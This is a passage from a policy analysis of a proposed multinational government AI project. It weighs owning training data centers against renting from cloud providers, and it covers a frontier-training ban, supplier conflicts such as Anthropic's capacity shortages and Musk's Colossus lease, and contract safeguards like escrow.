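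The ban would also have to apply beyond the founding countries. Schneier and Sanders say open-source and Chinese models are only a few months behind the leading labs. Forethought proposes offering shares and access to AI products to countries that stop frontier training, and excluding other countries from AI-related trade. If China refused, the ban would protect the project from competition by Amazon and Google but could not give it a monopoly.

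If governments enforced it, a ban would answer most of the objection. It might even give cloud companies more reason to rent out their machines, because they could no longer train their own frontier models on them. But the project would still benefit from controlling the machines, because enforcement could stop, as it did for a year with the American law on TikTok. A cloud company with the chips, a license and a research team could then start a large training run within days. If the project owned the largest training sites, the company would first have to find or build replacements, which would give governments months or years to respond.

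Hastings-Woodhouse raises an alternative in which the US government takes up the available computing itself. Inspectors would then not have to judge individual training runs, but the approach would apply only to machines under American authority and could leave ordinary customers short of capacity.

### The case for leaving the ties in place

The simplest plan would change the lab's owner but keep its cloud suppliers, which already have working machines and the money to build more. Even a wealthy group of governments would struggle to match them quickly. Forethought wants training runs three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. If a company would use one gigawatt, the project would need three to ten, which would cost $135 billion to $450 billion at the example site's price of $45 billion per gigawatt.

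Operating skill is another good reason to leave the infrastructure with established cloud companies. *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) argues that the US public sector could not build frontier AI without private partners and that supporters of public AI underestimate how specialized the work is. The troubles of smaller cloud companies support this argument. Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda after Lambda missed a lease deadline, according to the industry analyst Patience, and up to $44.6 billion of its business with Nscale depends on financing that is not yet in place. Anthropic itself is concerned about the "limited operating history" of some outside data center operators (Сизов, 2026, *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію*), and a new government operator would have none.

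Keeping several suppliers also protects a lab when one of them fails. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who thinks this gives Anthropic more room for error than smaller labs. The same analyst warns that a contract for capacity is not the same as a site with permits and power.

These arguments are convincing for the first year or two, and for serving older models. They are weaker for training the most advanced models, because a cloud company that develops its own AI has different interests from the customer renting its infrastructure. The *Wall Street Journal* obtained a draft of Anthropic's filing in October 2026. According to the newspaper's account, as summarized in *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀？* (張, 2026), Anthropic was having trouble getting enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly regarded it as a competitor. Anthropic had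 also complained that Amazon's engineers were too slow to add Claude's new features to Bedrock, while the engineers were frustrated that they could not customize Claude more deeply.

Customers have noticed the shortage. In a November survey that Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude had recently had work slowed or blocked by usage limits. The figure was 32% for Gemini, which runs on its owner's machines, but only 37% for ChatGPT, even though OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing. Anthropic's fast growth probably explains its shortage better than hostility from the cloud companies it rents from.

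Musk said that SpaceX would give Anthropic a reasonable way out of the Colossus lease but "might need it back at some point" if computing became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He also claimed a right to reclaim the machines if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, though Fortune did not find this condition in the formal announcement. If a joint project accepted such a condition, one businessman could decide that the governments' AI was harmful and stop it by taking back the machines.

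A project could write better contracts that rule out early termination and give it the right to bring in its own operators if the cloud company fails to perform. Kalash recommends that governments negotiate continuity obligations and put essential model infrastructure in escrow, where an independent party holds it and releases it under agreed conditions. For a data center, the escrow could include the software that assigns work to the chips. These terms would protect the project well against a sudden cutoff.

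Contracts would protect the project less well against slower forms of pressure. A contract signed in 2027 can't specify which chips a cloud company must install in 2031, and a cloud company that also competes with the project can always find a technical reason to serve its own lab first. The conflict would also be sharper than it is for Anthropic, because the project would be asking its cloud providers to stop training their most valuable models. A project that relied on them would do best to buy its main training sites before the ban took effect, while it could still offer them something in return.
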